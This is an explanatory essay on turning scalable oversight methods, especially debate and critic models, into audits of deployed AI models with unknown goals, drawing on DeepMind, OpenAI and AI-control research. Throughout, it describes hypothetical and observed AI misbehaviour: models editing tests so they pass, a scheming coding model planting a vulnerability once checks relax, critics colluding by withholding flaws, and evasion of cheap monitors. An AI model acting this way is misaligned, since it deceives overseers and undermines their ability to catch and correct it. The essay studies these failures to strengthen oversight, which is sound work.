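# Using scalable oversight methods to monitor AI models whose goals are unknown

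## Scalable oversight, learned goals and monitoring

Scalable oversight is a family of methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge well unaided. Most of the methods use a second AI system, which might look for mistakes in the first system's work or argue against it in front of a human judge. Researchers developed these methods mainly to improve training, because a better-informed judge gives more accurate feedback for shaping the model. Google DeepMind calls the field "amplified oversight".

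Once a model is in use, its developers also need to know whether a particular program or research result it produces is sound, and they may not know what goals the model acquired in training. Oversight methods seem well suited to checking such work, though most of the research on them concerns training.

### Where human feedback fails

Developers train chatbots and coding assistants partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a request, and people compare or score them. A reward model learns to predict those judgments. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy toward answers with higher predicted scores. The procedure works because judging an answer usually takes less effort than writing one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this as an assumption of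 its research programme and notes that it does not hold for every task.

Judging an AI's output is sometimes too much work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts. If it delivers a contract of several thousand pages, even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that the text achieves what the client wanted, and training requires a great many reliable verdicts. The paper proposes using a second AI that specialises in finding flaws in contracts. When this AI points to a few lines, a lawyer can quickly decide whether they defeat the client's purpose. The lawyer learns much less if it points to nothing, because the contract may be sound or the second AI may have missed a flaw.

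Short outputs can also be too hard for a judge to evaluate. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo program played in a game of Go. Experts watching did not at first realise how good the move was.

Human reviewers already run into these limits in ordinary work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used a model to recheck ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless, and confirmed hundreds of errors. The contractors who reviewed code for the same project had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each example, but they still lacked knowledge of some of the software libraries involved.

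Random mistakes by raters add noise, but consistent mistakes do more damage because training rewards behaviour that exploits them. Shah and colleagues note that reward models tend to favour longer answers, and that raters' preference for views like their own may explain why models learn to flatter. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed.

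### Four ways to help the judge

Shah and colleagues say that amplified oversight should produce feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect. Critique, debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are attempts to get closer to that standard.

In critique, a critic model comments on possible errors in the policy's answer to a question, and a human judge reads the comments before scoring the answer. To train such a critic, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in model-written code, describe each bug, and then rate several critiques of the altered code. They trained a reward model to predict these ratings and rewarded the critic for critiques with high predicted ratings. The planted bugs gave raters something definite to check, but the critic's reward still depended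 on human approval, and the critic sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people looking for flaws in written answers found about 50% more with a model's help.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate, a contest between two AI players. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge picks the player who gave the most true and useful information. Only one player can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. If the question is where someone should go on holiday, one player might propose Alaska and the other Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can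 follow this one line of argument to a point that is easy to settle, without surveying every destination. The method depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, and theorists have since tried to ensure this with more elaborate rules.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes its copies better assistants in the next round. In the basic version, the model learns by imitating the combined answers and nobody scores them, so the person's way of splitting questions and combining results is the only definition of a good answer. The experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program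 in place of the person, so they did not test whether people can split up real tasks in this way.

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues introduced, uses earlier models to help a person evaluate the next one. Their example is an AI that writes a fantasy novel. Assessing a whole novel for every round of feedback would take the user a great deal of time, so helper models summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The user judges the novel with their help, and a reward model trained on those judgments provides the reward for the writing model. Developers train the helpers by the same procedure on their narrower tasks. If the helpers don't cover some aspect of the book, the writing model may develop it in any direction. Leike and colleagues also left open whether small errors by the helpers grow into larger ones as the chain of models gets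 longer.

No one has yet decisively compared these methods in practical use. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) covered debate, recursive reward modelling and a technique that scores individual reasoning steps, and concluded that it was too early to rank them for AI agents in production.

### Flawed rewards and goals that generalise badly

Better judging helps most directly with flawed rewards. A developer who wants working software may reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) reports that if the training environment has even a slight fault, the model often edits the tests so that they always pass. The model then earns a high reward for software that does not work. In some cases, models that learned to do this also behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to coding. DeepMind calls this exploitation of a flawed reward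 "specification gaming". Scalable oversight should help here, because a critic that points out the edited tests would let the judge withhold the reward.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when every reward is correct, because the training examples may fit more than one goal and the model may learn one that the developer did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which brings a reward of 10. Nothing else is rewarded. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

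Langosco and colleagues use R for the intended objective (here, collecting the coin) and R′ for the objective the agent appears to pursue (here, moving right). Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little reward under R and appears to pursue R′ instead. If the agent had merely fallen into pits, that would have been a capability failure. R and R′ called for the same actions in the training levels, so even a perfect training score could not have been used to tell which objective the agent was pursuing.

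The failure itself did not fully reveal the agent's goal either. The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, and the researchers needed further experiments to favour "move right" over that explanation. The agent also missed the coin less often than an agent blind to coins would have, so it was not completely indifferent to the coin.

When the researchers placed the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably in the new ones. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere. But the experimenters knew which feature of the game to vary, while the developer of a general-purpose model has to guess which accidental regularities in a vast training set have become goals.

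An ideal judge who watched every training run of CoinRun would have approved them all, because the agent did collect the coin each time it succeeded. More accurate feedback on those levels could not have corrected the goal. Shah and colleagues therefore use amplified oversight against specification gaming, and rely on training over a wider range of situations to deal with goals that generalise badly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, makes a similar division. It also warns that models which learned to debate honestly in training may not still do so in deployment.

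The two problems can combine. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding model that is rewarded for how many of its code changes a company uses. Human reviewers miss subtle faults, so the reward is flawed, and the model learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code. While reviewers are strict, both aims lead to mostly the same behavior. Once the developers trust the model and relax their checks, the model adds a vulnerability that later lets it install code without review. A model is scheming if it behaves well during training or testing in order to pursue other goals later.

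Researchers still disagree about how likely training is to produce such a model. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues considered specification gaming very common. They thought it somewhere between very unlikely and plausible that bad generalisation would produce undesirable long-term goals, and had not yet seen an example. Even a small chance matters to someone checking a deployed model, because the model's learned goals, meaning what it actually pursues, may differ from what its training rewarded, and good scores do not rule this out.

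### Two lines of defence

DeepMind's safety plan, as Shah and colleagues present it, has two lines of defence. The first is to try to train an aligned model, one that pursues the goals its developers intend. Developers use amplified oversight to improve their feedback, then search for unusual situations in which the model needs more feedback. The second is to limit the harm if that effort fails. Developers restrict what the model can access and monitor what it does, much as a company guards against an untrustworthy employee. AI control is the research agenda that seeks safety even if the deployed model is working against its developers. Infobae's *Google DeepMind tiene un plan para protegerse si sus agentes de IA* (2026) reports that DeepMind has since drawn up a plan of this kind for AI agents inside its own research organisation.

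Monitoring is central to the second line. A monitor is a system that checks a model's outputs or actions during deployment and flags some of them. Dragan and colleagues stress that a monitor must identify actions whose safety it cannot determine, and should then block them or send them for further review. This further review, called an audit, examines a selected output or action more closely and takes more resources. Depending on the result, the developers might replace a suspicious action with a safer one or, in an extreme case, shut the model down.

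Two measures of a monitor's performance are recall, the share of real problems that it flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are real problems. Suppose a coding model submits 10,000 changes, ten of which contain sabotage, and the monitor flags 100 changes, including eight of the ten. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. Shah and colleagues suggest starting with a monitor that uses few resources and has high recall but low precision, then passing its flags to more precise systems that use more resources. These systems check only the flagged changes, so any sabotage the first monitor misses will go undetected unless something else catches it.

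The monitor is usually an AI model too, so it may not be reliable either. Researchers on AI control call a model trusted if they judge it unlikely to be scheming, often because it is too weak to scheme effectively, and untrusted if it may be scheming. A trusted model can still be an inaccurate monitor, because it may not understand the work of a much stronger model. A strong untrusted model might understand the work but deliberately not report problems, which researchers call collusion.

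How much harm a missed bad action can cause depends on where the model works. Buhl and colleagues restrict their argument for debate to low-stakes settings, in which a few bad actions cannot cause unacceptable harm before developers correct them. An agent that can copy confidential files or disable a safeguard might cause such harm with a single action.

Shah and colleagues expect oversight methods to help in both of their lines of defence, first in training an aligned model and then in monitoring a model whose training may have failed. In their plan, monitors that use little compute pass the most suspicious or unclear cases to stronger monitors, which can use debate or another form of amplified oversight. Monitoring is a new use for these methods, which researchers developed to help train models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that much of the research uses oversight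 to produce training signals, whereas in deployment the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. In Irving and colleagues' proposal, a trained model could give its answer without a debate. Can methods developed to help train an aligned model still help when that training may have failed?

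## What changes when a training method becomes an audit

Developers can hold a debate during training, to decide which output to reward, or after deployment, to decide whether a finished piece of work is sound. The players, judge and rules can be the same in both cases, but the reasons for expecting the players to be honest differ. For example, suppose a company wants a model to speed up the login service on its website.

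### Debate as a source of reward

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and the first author of its safety plan, gave a description of debate off the cuff in answer to a question. Zach Stein-Perlman posted it on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety discussion site, around the end of 2024. In Shah's version, the policy receives a task, x, and writes two possible outputs, y₁ and y₂. For the login service, y₁ might store the results of a slow database query so that the service doesn't have to repeat it. Suppose y₂ is faster still, but only because it no longer checks whether a user's session has expired.

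Two debaters, typically copies of the same model, then argue before a judge, each defending one output. The defender of y₁ points out the missing check. The defender of y₂ may answer that another part of the service performs it, and the defender of y₁ can quote that part to show that it does not. The judge chooses y₁.

Developers use this verdict to assign a reward of +1 to the winning debater and −1 to the loser. Reinforcement learning then uses these rewards to adjust the debaters' weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour. Developers also record that y₁ beat y₂ and train the policy on that pair, for example with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the other.

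A debater that wins with probability p has an expected reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Training therefore favours whatever way of arguing wins most often. If pointing out real flaws wins more debates than bluffing, the debaters should learn to point out real flaws.

Shah first said that the debaters would have an incentive to say which output is better. A reader objected that a debater assigned to y₂ has an incentive to praise y₂, however bad it is. Shah agreed that the statement was wrong for this procedure. The weaker hope is that the debate as a whole brings out the relevant facts, so that the judge picks the better output. Shah also suggested letting one debater choose which output to defend, which would give that debater a reason to choose the better one.

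### Debate as a check on a finished action

The company has now deployed the model, which submits a change to the login service. A monitor flags the change because it affects code that controls access. This time the debaters have only one piece of work to examine, so one argues that the change is safe to accept and the other argues that it is not. The auditors read the exchange, then accept the change, reject it or investigate further. Nobody gives a reward or updates any model's weights.

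Shah ended the description with this use. Developers could rerun the debate on especially suspicious actions, and ideally it would show why each action was good or bad.

| | Debate in training | Debate as an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A task and two sampled outputs | One action that the deployed model has proposed or taken |
| Output | Rewards for the debaters and a preference for training the policy | A decision about the action, with reasons |
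| Frequency of bad cases | Often high, since one of the two outputs is usually worse | Possibly a few in many thousands |
| Cost of a wrong verdict | One misleading training example | Possibly an accepted act of sabotage |
| Available responses | Adjust the weights, improve the judge, repeat | Reject or undo the action, restrict or withdraw the model |

A judge who is good enough for training may not be good enough for an audit. Suppose the judge reaches the right verdict in 90% of debates. In training, about 1,000 of every 10,000 comparisons then push the policy in the wrong direction, but the other 9,000 outweigh them as long as the mistakes are random. Suppose the deployed model then submits 10,000 changes, five of which are sabotage, and the company holds a debate on each change. The chance that the judge catches all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least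 one gets through.

Even that figure holds only if the judge's errors fall at random. A scheming model could wait for a kind of change that the judge understands poorly, and the judge's average accuracy would then be a poor guide to its accuracy in the cases that matter.

Errors also do different damage in an audit. During training, a wrong verdict makes the policy slightly more likely to write a certain sort of code, and later comparisons can reverse this. In an audit, it puts a specific change into the login service. The company will notice and repair the change if it merely slows the page down, but may not repair it in time if it lets an attacker in.

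One advantage of the audit is that the company can treat a confirmed act of sabotage as evidence about the model. In training, a sabotaged output that loses its debate becomes one more preference pair among thousands, and perhaps nobody reads the transcript. After an audit, the company can re-examine everything the model has submitted, cut off its access to sensitive systems or stop using it. The company could also train on the result, though Shah and colleagues warn that a model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up.

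### Why fixed weights matter

The theoretical case for debate is about equilibria, in which neither player could win more often by changing how it argues. Theorists try to design rules under which honest players do well at equilibrium. All of this theory depends on equilibrium behaviour, as Shah notes, and only training produces it. Even training may not reach equilibrium. In an online discussion of DeepMind's plan, one co-author acknowledged that what reinforcement learning finds in practice clearly diverges from the equilibrium.

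During an audit, nobody updates the weights, so a debater isn't rewarded for revealing a flaw or penalized for concealing one. The auditors can still tell the debaters to try to win, but this is only an instruction, and whether a debater argues honestly now depends on what it learned in training.

The weights were also fixed during each training debate, because the reward arrives after the debate ends and shapes the next version of the debater. Training differs from an audit because it corrects the debater between debates. If a debater begins to conceal flaws and loses because of it, the next update makes concealment a little less likely, and after thousands of updates the habit may disappear. An audit has no such updates, so the habit continues until somebody notices it.

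Several different learned goals could have earned the same rewards. A debater may have learned to report flaws, in which case it will probably report the missing session check in an audit too. It may instead have learned to win over judges, in which case it will mention the missing check only if that seems likely to persuade this judge. Or it may be scheming, and have argued well in training only because it would have been corrected for arguing badly. The training transcripts could be identical in all three cases, so they may not show which goal the debater learned, which was also the difficulty with the CoinRun agent.

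Honest habits may persist after deployment, because an audit can look almost exactly like a training debate and models often behave similarly in similar situations. But a result about which strategy earns the most reward does not establish which strategy a particular debater learned. The doubt is greatest in unusual cases, which resemble the training debates least and which a monitor is most likely to flag.

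Using the same model for every role makes matters worse. Shah would ideally use debaters about as capable as the policy, often the same model. This helps in training, because the debater then has whatever information the policy has about weak points in its code. But in an audit, the accuser may share the policy's goals. If the policy removed the session check deliberately, a copy of it may have the same reason not to report the removal.

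Shah, in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, classes debate theory as alignment research and critique models as useful for either alignment or control. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI control, replied that it is more useful to distinguish between two reasons for thinking that a deployment is safe, either that the AI would not do anything bad or that it could not do so without getting caught. Debate in training supports the first reason, while an audit is supposed to support the second. An audit that works only when the model is well-intentioned provides little of that support.

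This seems to call for the conservative test that control researchers use, in which they replace the untrusted model with one that works against its overseers. Shah objects that such a test ignores how scalable oversight is meant to work, which is by producing a trustworthy model in the first place. A fairer test would start with a hostile model and see whether debate training corrects it. This is a good defence of debate as a training method, but it does not apply to a company auditing a model with unknown goals, because a hostile model is one of the possibilities the company needs to rule out.

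### What an auditor can still use

Some of what a debater contributes does not depend on its motives. Suppose the accuser says that the new code accepts expired sessions, and names the line. An engineer can test this by trying to use the service with an expired session. If the attempt succeeds, the flaw is real, whatever the debater was trying to achieve. If it fails, the engineer has lost some time to a false accusation, but the company can still accept the change.

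Claims that the auditors cannot test are much weaker evidence than claims they can. For example, the defender might claim that a separate service rejects expired sessions. If the auditors have no access to that service, they have to decide whether to believe a model whose goals they do not know. Silence from the accuser is even weaker evidence, since the accuser may have found a flaw and withheld it.

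The debater's skill also survives, to the extent that the debater uses it. The chance that an audit exposes a given flaw is roughly

f × r × v,

where f is the chance that the accuser finds the flaw, r the chance that it reports a flaw it has found, and v the chance that the judge confirms a flaw that it reports. Debate training should raise f, and perhaps v as well if the debater learns to present evidence clearly. While training continues, the reward also pushes r upwards, because a debater that leaves out its best point tends to lose. In an audit, r depends on the model's learned goals.

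If f and v are both 0.9 and the accuser reports everything it finds, the audit exposes 81% of flaws. If the accuser reports only half of what it finds, the audit exposes about 40%. The reporting rate r can also vary from flaw to flaw. A debater might report every accidental bug it finds but none of the flaws that a copy of itself planted. Developers who tested it on accidental bugs would then measure 81%, even though the audit would expose no sabotage.

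### Better rewards

Supporters of debate claim at least three benefits: better rewards in training, more capable overseers and direct audits of deployed models. In the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post, people disagreed about each of these separately.

Shah mainly wanted to improve rewards. Stein-Perlman quoted a description of the problem as needing to "provide a reward signal that the AI cannot hack". Shah expected better rewards to make misaligned models less likely, especially models that exploit flaws in their reward and probably also scheming ones, but acknowledged that a model might still generalise badly.

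The main reply appears to be by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which works on AI control. It gives several reasons for wanting good rewards. One is that a flawed reward might lead a model to generalise in misaligned ways, such as scheming. According to the reply, a flawed reward does raise this risk, but probably not overwhelmingly. A model might also exploit the flaw in the kinds of situation it met in training. If the results could be catastrophic, developers would probably have seen milder versions from earlier models, so this failure is unlikely to surprise them. Finally, a model that exploits its reward is worse at its job. The reply describes preventing this as the most important way scalable oversight research could help.

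Shah agreed that the distinction mattered but was less sure how large the effects were, and thought bad rewards could have a large effect on scheming. Shah also agreed that exploitation of flawed rewards would not be surprising, and said that scheming might not be either, though it was somewhat more likely to be a surprise.

AI companies may not need much encouragement to adopt debate if usefulness is its main benefit. Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, guessed in a reply to Shah that if debate improved ordinary feedback, people trying to make models more capable would notice and adopt it anyway. Roger was more interested in whether debate works against schemers, or against subtle reward exploits that standard tests of feedback quality miss. Shah tentatively disagreed with Roger's guess, because debate has many fiddly design decisions and involves training several AI players together,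 so each attempt takes a lot of resources. In early 2025, Shah said that debate did not work yet, but thought it would more likely than not produce decent results in some language-model domain by the end of the year.

A company that trained its coding model with effective debates might reasonably begin an audit expecting less sabotage, because the debates produced better rewards. But it cannot infer from the training method whether the code change now awaiting approval is sabotage.

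### More capable overseers

Shah also thought that debate training would produce better monitors. Given the same base model, debate should make an AI better at tasks whose answers cannot be scored independently. Shah counted untrusted monitoring, in which the monitor is itself an untrusted model, as one of these tasks.

Shlegeris disagreed. Dangerous actions are rare, so anyone training a monitor has to create artificial examples of them. Whoever creates an example already knows it is dangerous and can reward the monitor for flagging it. Debate is meant to help a judge who does not know the right answer, which is not the case here. Shlegeris allowed that something like debate might help generate the examples, but considered that a structurally different use.

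Shah then described two other ways debate could help. Developers could use it to train a general-purpose reasoner, then instruct that model to act as a monitor. A monitor trained on artificial sabotage might learn to recognise superficial signs that the examples are artificial, such as an odd variable name, and miss real sabotage. A general reasoner would be less prone to this, and developers could keep the artificial examples for testing it. Alternatively, they could train a monitor on the artificial examples but use debate to decide which ones were dangerous. Some actions meant to be dangerous turn out to be harmless, and a monitor that learns to flag those will raise false alarms.

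Even after these replies, Shlegeris's point still holds for monitors that developers train directly on examples with reliable labels. The value of the alternatives depends on how badly such monitors overfit and how many of the artificial examples have the wrong label, neither of which Shlegeris or Shah had measured. Shah attributed part of the disagreement to taste. Shah tends to be more enthusiastic than Shlegeris about a technique that has a broad argument behind it but no very compelling application yet, because Shah expects people to find better uses for it later.

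Both sides were arguing about f, how good the monitor would be at its task. A more skilful monitor may still choose not to report what it finds, and a scheming one could use its skill to write a convincing defence of a bad change.

Shah thinks smaller models are less likely to scheme, and mentioned that debate might let developers get the same competence from a smaller base model. A company could then have a reviewer that understands the code and that it has some independent reason to trust. But if researchers trusted the model because it was weak, they would have to check whether that reason still held after debate training made it more capable.

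### Direct audits

The reply that appears to be by Shlegeris argued that if developers are worried about a small number of catastrophic actions, using debaters to audit those actions in deployment is basically the same as untrusted monitoring, and the developers have to worry about collusion. Shah did not dispute this, and went on to discuss how debate might improve untrusted monitors.

The condition about small numbers matters. Suppose the coding model regularly takes shortcuts that make the login service a little less reliable, and the debaters fail to report most of them. The company still has many chances to find one, by reading a sample of changes or tracing a fault to its source, and can correct the model before much harm is done. But if the model plants a single vulnerability that gives an attacker control of the system, the debaters' silence about that one change can be enough to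 cause serious harm.

The timing of the audit matters for the same reason. In the online discussion of the plan by Shah and colleagues, a reader asked whether developers would have to stop an agent periodically to debate what it was doing. One of the plan's authors answered that they could hold the debate afterwards. The reader then asked whether debate was meant to prevent bad actions or only to serve as an audit, from which developers might learn that it was time to withdraw a model. The author expected it to be an audit, if developers used it at deployment at all.

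A debate held after the model acts can still prevent harm if it leads the company to reverse a change or withdraw the model before it acts again. But it cannot recover a file that the model has already sent to an outsider. The company would have to hold irreversible actions like that until the debate was over, and accept the delay.

The reader also doubted the judge, which under the plan could be the previous generation of AI, already aligned. The reader did not think any fully aligned model existed, and expected each generation to be at most as well aligned as the one before. The author thought alignment could either improve or worsen from one generation to the next, since a more powerful model might be better at finding the situations in which it would misbehave, and developers could then train its successor on a wider range of them.

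Finally, the reader worried that a sufficiently capable AI would fool the cheap first monitor, so that the debaters would never see its worst actions. The author agreed that this was a failure to watch for, but wanted a more detailed argument. The author said that any approach to alignment might fail and leave an AI able to evade every other defence, and was not trying to answer that general objection. Someone proposing a training method can reasonably set the objection aside, because a method that usually produces aligned models is valuable even if it sometimes fails. But an auditor who does not know a model's goals has to allow that the model may be one of the failures.

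## Critics and evidence a judge can check

Critique is the simplest oversight method to use in an audit because it adds only one model, the critic, and the judge only has to check its objections.

### An audit from start to finish

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics partly on programming puzzles. In one puzzle, a program receives two whole numbers, n and s, and must arrange n points into a tree, in which every point except the root has a parent. A point's size is the number of points below it plus one, and all the sizes must add up to s. If no such tree exists, the program should print "No".

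Three points can form only two shapes. In a chain, the sizes are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6. If the other two points hang directly from the root, the sizes are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5. So when n is 3, the program should print "No" unless s is 5 or 6. One model wrote a program that got this wrong, and an audit could catch the mistake as follows.

1. The policy submits its program, which prints "No" if s is below n or above n(n + 1)/2, and otherwise builds a tree.
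2. The critic reads the puzzle and the program and takes a stance. In this case it disagrees that the program is correct.
3. The critic cites a specific flaw. The sizes can never add up to less than 2n − 1, so the program's lower limit of n lets through some impossible requests. The critic suggests trying n = 3 and s = 3.
4. The judge runs the program on that input. The program prints "Yes" and hangs points 2 and 3 from point 1. The judge adds up 3 + 1 + 1 and gets 5, when the request was for 3.
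5. The judge rejects the program.

The judge did not have to find the bad input or understand the rest of the program, which includes a binary search and a quadratic formula. If the critic had written only that the lower limit looked suspicious, the judge would have had to do the mathematics or trust the critic.

### Failing inputs and silence

A failing input is evidence of a flaw whatever the critic's motives, but a hostile critic can still choose which flaws to reveal. It might report a harmless bug to appear diligent and leave out a dangerous one, so a confirmed flaw is no evidence that the rest of the work is sound.

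How much a critic's silence is worth depends on f and r, its chances of finding a flaw and of reporting one it has found. Suppose a share p of all programs have a serious flaw. If the critic never raises a false objection, the chance that a program it approves is nevertheless flawed is

p(1 − fr) / (1 − pfr).

Suppose 10% of programs are flawed and the critic finds the flaw in 90% of those. If the critic reports every flaw it finds, only 1.1% of the programs it approves are flawed. If it reports half of them, the figure is 5.8%. If it reports none, the figure is 10%, as it would be without the audit. The judge cannot tell from an approval which of these cases applies.

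Even a critic with no reason to hide anything may miss a lot. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) tested 14 models on whether programs satisfied stated properties, such as never producing a number too large to store. In one run of 6,994 checks, the models wrongly approved a program 1,069 times and raised a false alarm only 148 times. The ratio between these errors depends partly on how many of the programs were faulty. In the most common failure, which an auditor should expect, the model analysed the code without considering the input that triggers the problem.

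A false objection also gives the judge little evidence either way, and judges don't always notice this. In another puzzle used by Elasky and colleagues, a program had to count the points needed to seal off a circle on a grid. The critic correctly said the program was wrong, but described a formula the program didn't use. The judge spotted the critic's error and approved the program with 99% confidence. It had also tested a radius of 10, but it took the expected answer from the program's own formula, so the program was bound to pass. The researchers say instead that the judge ignored a valid counterexample at radius zero, but the program in their full transcript handles radius zero correctly.

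Even a real failing input proves a flaw only if people agree on the right output. Elasky and colleagues reviewed all 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a widely used set of coding problems, and found faults in the instructions or tests of 646. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January that means ten dates, but the test required nine. A critic could correctly predict that a program following the instructions would fail this test. Someone auditing a deployed model's work often has only an informal request to go by, so some demonstrated "failures" will be disagreements about what the user wanted.

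The same researchers left mathematics out of their main experiments for a related reason. In one trial, the policy's final number matched the answer key, but the check was worthless because the critic had accepted an unproved step on which the whole argument depended.

### From human ratings to tests that run

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, by William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, reports the first substantial experiments with language-model critics. People looked for flaws in short summaries, sometimes with the help of eight model-written criticisms. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that a person had planted and tried to disguise. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's criticisms and 27% without them. The people who had written these summaries judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, against 73% of the unassisted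 reviewers', so the help did not noticeably lower the quality of what reviewers reported. But the critic had to criticise every summary, even a perfect one, so these results don't show when a critic should offer no criticism.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether models could describe all the flaws they could detect. They had a model write two answers to the same question and compared two ways of choosing the better one. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw, and the second used the model's written criticisms, after a person had judged how serious they were. For summaries, the estimates picked better answers than the criticisms did, and the gap was about the same for larger models. This suggests that the criticisms left out information the models had about flaws. The researchers also raise a more mundane possibility, that a model may detect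 the writing style of a careless contractor without identifying what is wrong with the summary. On addition problems and reading-comprehension questions, the criticisms picked better answers than the estimates did.

McAleese and colleagues tested a critic, CriticGPT, on code instead of summaries. People preferred its comments to those of paid reviewers in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors, and it caught more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. One of its comments identified a flaw that an engineer can confirm in a minute. A program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called /safedir, but it checked only that the file's path began with those characters, so a file in a folder with a longer name, such as /safedir-old, would pass.

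Critics that listed more problems caught more real bugs but also reported more false or trivial ones, and researchers could adjust this tradeoff with a search setting. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones. In the recheck of ChatGPT training data, human reviewers agreed in 24% of the flagged cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's quality. Without a critic, a second rater marked supposedly flawless answers down that far only 6% of the time, so the flags were useful for deciding where to look.

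All of this code was short, and the researchers did not test bugs spread across several files. Later critics, including a code reviewer that OpenAI has deployed, work on larger codebases. Researchers also came to rely less on people's opinions of a critique and more on automatic tests of its claims. In *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), a model had to write an input that made an incorrect program fail, and a computer ran the program to check. The best model at the time succeeded for fewer than 9% of the incorrect programs, even though its rating suggested that it could solve up to 48% of the same problems from scratch.

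Models have since become useful at the related task of finding inputs that make a simulated control system, such as a car's automatic transmission, break one of its requirements. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a model receives a score after each attempt for how close the system came to failing, and uses it to choose the next input. The model outperformed widely used search tools on 14 of 21 requirements.

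Developers can also use such checks to train critics. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) describes a method that removes one assumption from a mathematical theorem. The model must then find a counterexample to the resulting statement. Rewarding valid counterexamples leaves the critic much less room to earn credit by sounding convincing than CriticGPT's human ratings did.

### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues measured whether the judge reached the right verdict, which is more relevant to an audit than a count of useful comments. They used 976 programming puzzles with hidden tests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The answer is correct only if every cell matches.

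In each of five pairings, a stronger model played both the policy and the critic, and a weaker model was the judge. The policy answered the puzzle, and the critic said whether it agreed and why. Both gave two rounds of speeches before the judge decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the policy argues for its own answer without a critic.

The judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for verdicts of "correct" and one for verdicts of "incorrect". Each F1 score is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. If 75% of the answers are right and a judge approves everything, its accuracy is 75%, but its macro-F1 is only about 43% because it never identifies a wrong answer.

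In the table below, the first column of figures shows how many points debate added to the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy. The critics' recall and precision are calculated from the researchers' reported counts. The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own, first in consultancy and then in debate.

| Policy and critic | Judge | Puzzles | Gain from debate | Critic's recall | Critic's precision | Judge checked |
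|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 73% | 85% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | +14.0 | 78% | 97% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | ARC | +15.7 | 49% | 92% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 47% | 83% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 63% | 67% | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped on three pairings and made no measurable difference on the other two, though the experiment could have missed gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points there. The gain for the largest Qwen model depended on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the judge did better in consultancy and debate's advantage shrank to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable figure. With that figure, the three gains range from roughly 7 to 16 points. Extra computing does not seem to explain them, at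 least on code. When the researchers gave the Qwen judges a second consultant in place of a critic, the larger judge showed no clear improvement and the smaller one did worse.

Debate's advantage over consultancy came mostly from judges endorsing fewer wrong answers. With the Gemini models, the judge endorsed a wrong answer in 18.3% of all cases after consultancy and 8.3% after debate. The rate fell from 27.7% after consultancy to 18.5% after debate with the Opus models, and from 16.0% to 8.7% with the largest Qwen model. Debate did not make judges reject more correct answers with any of these models.

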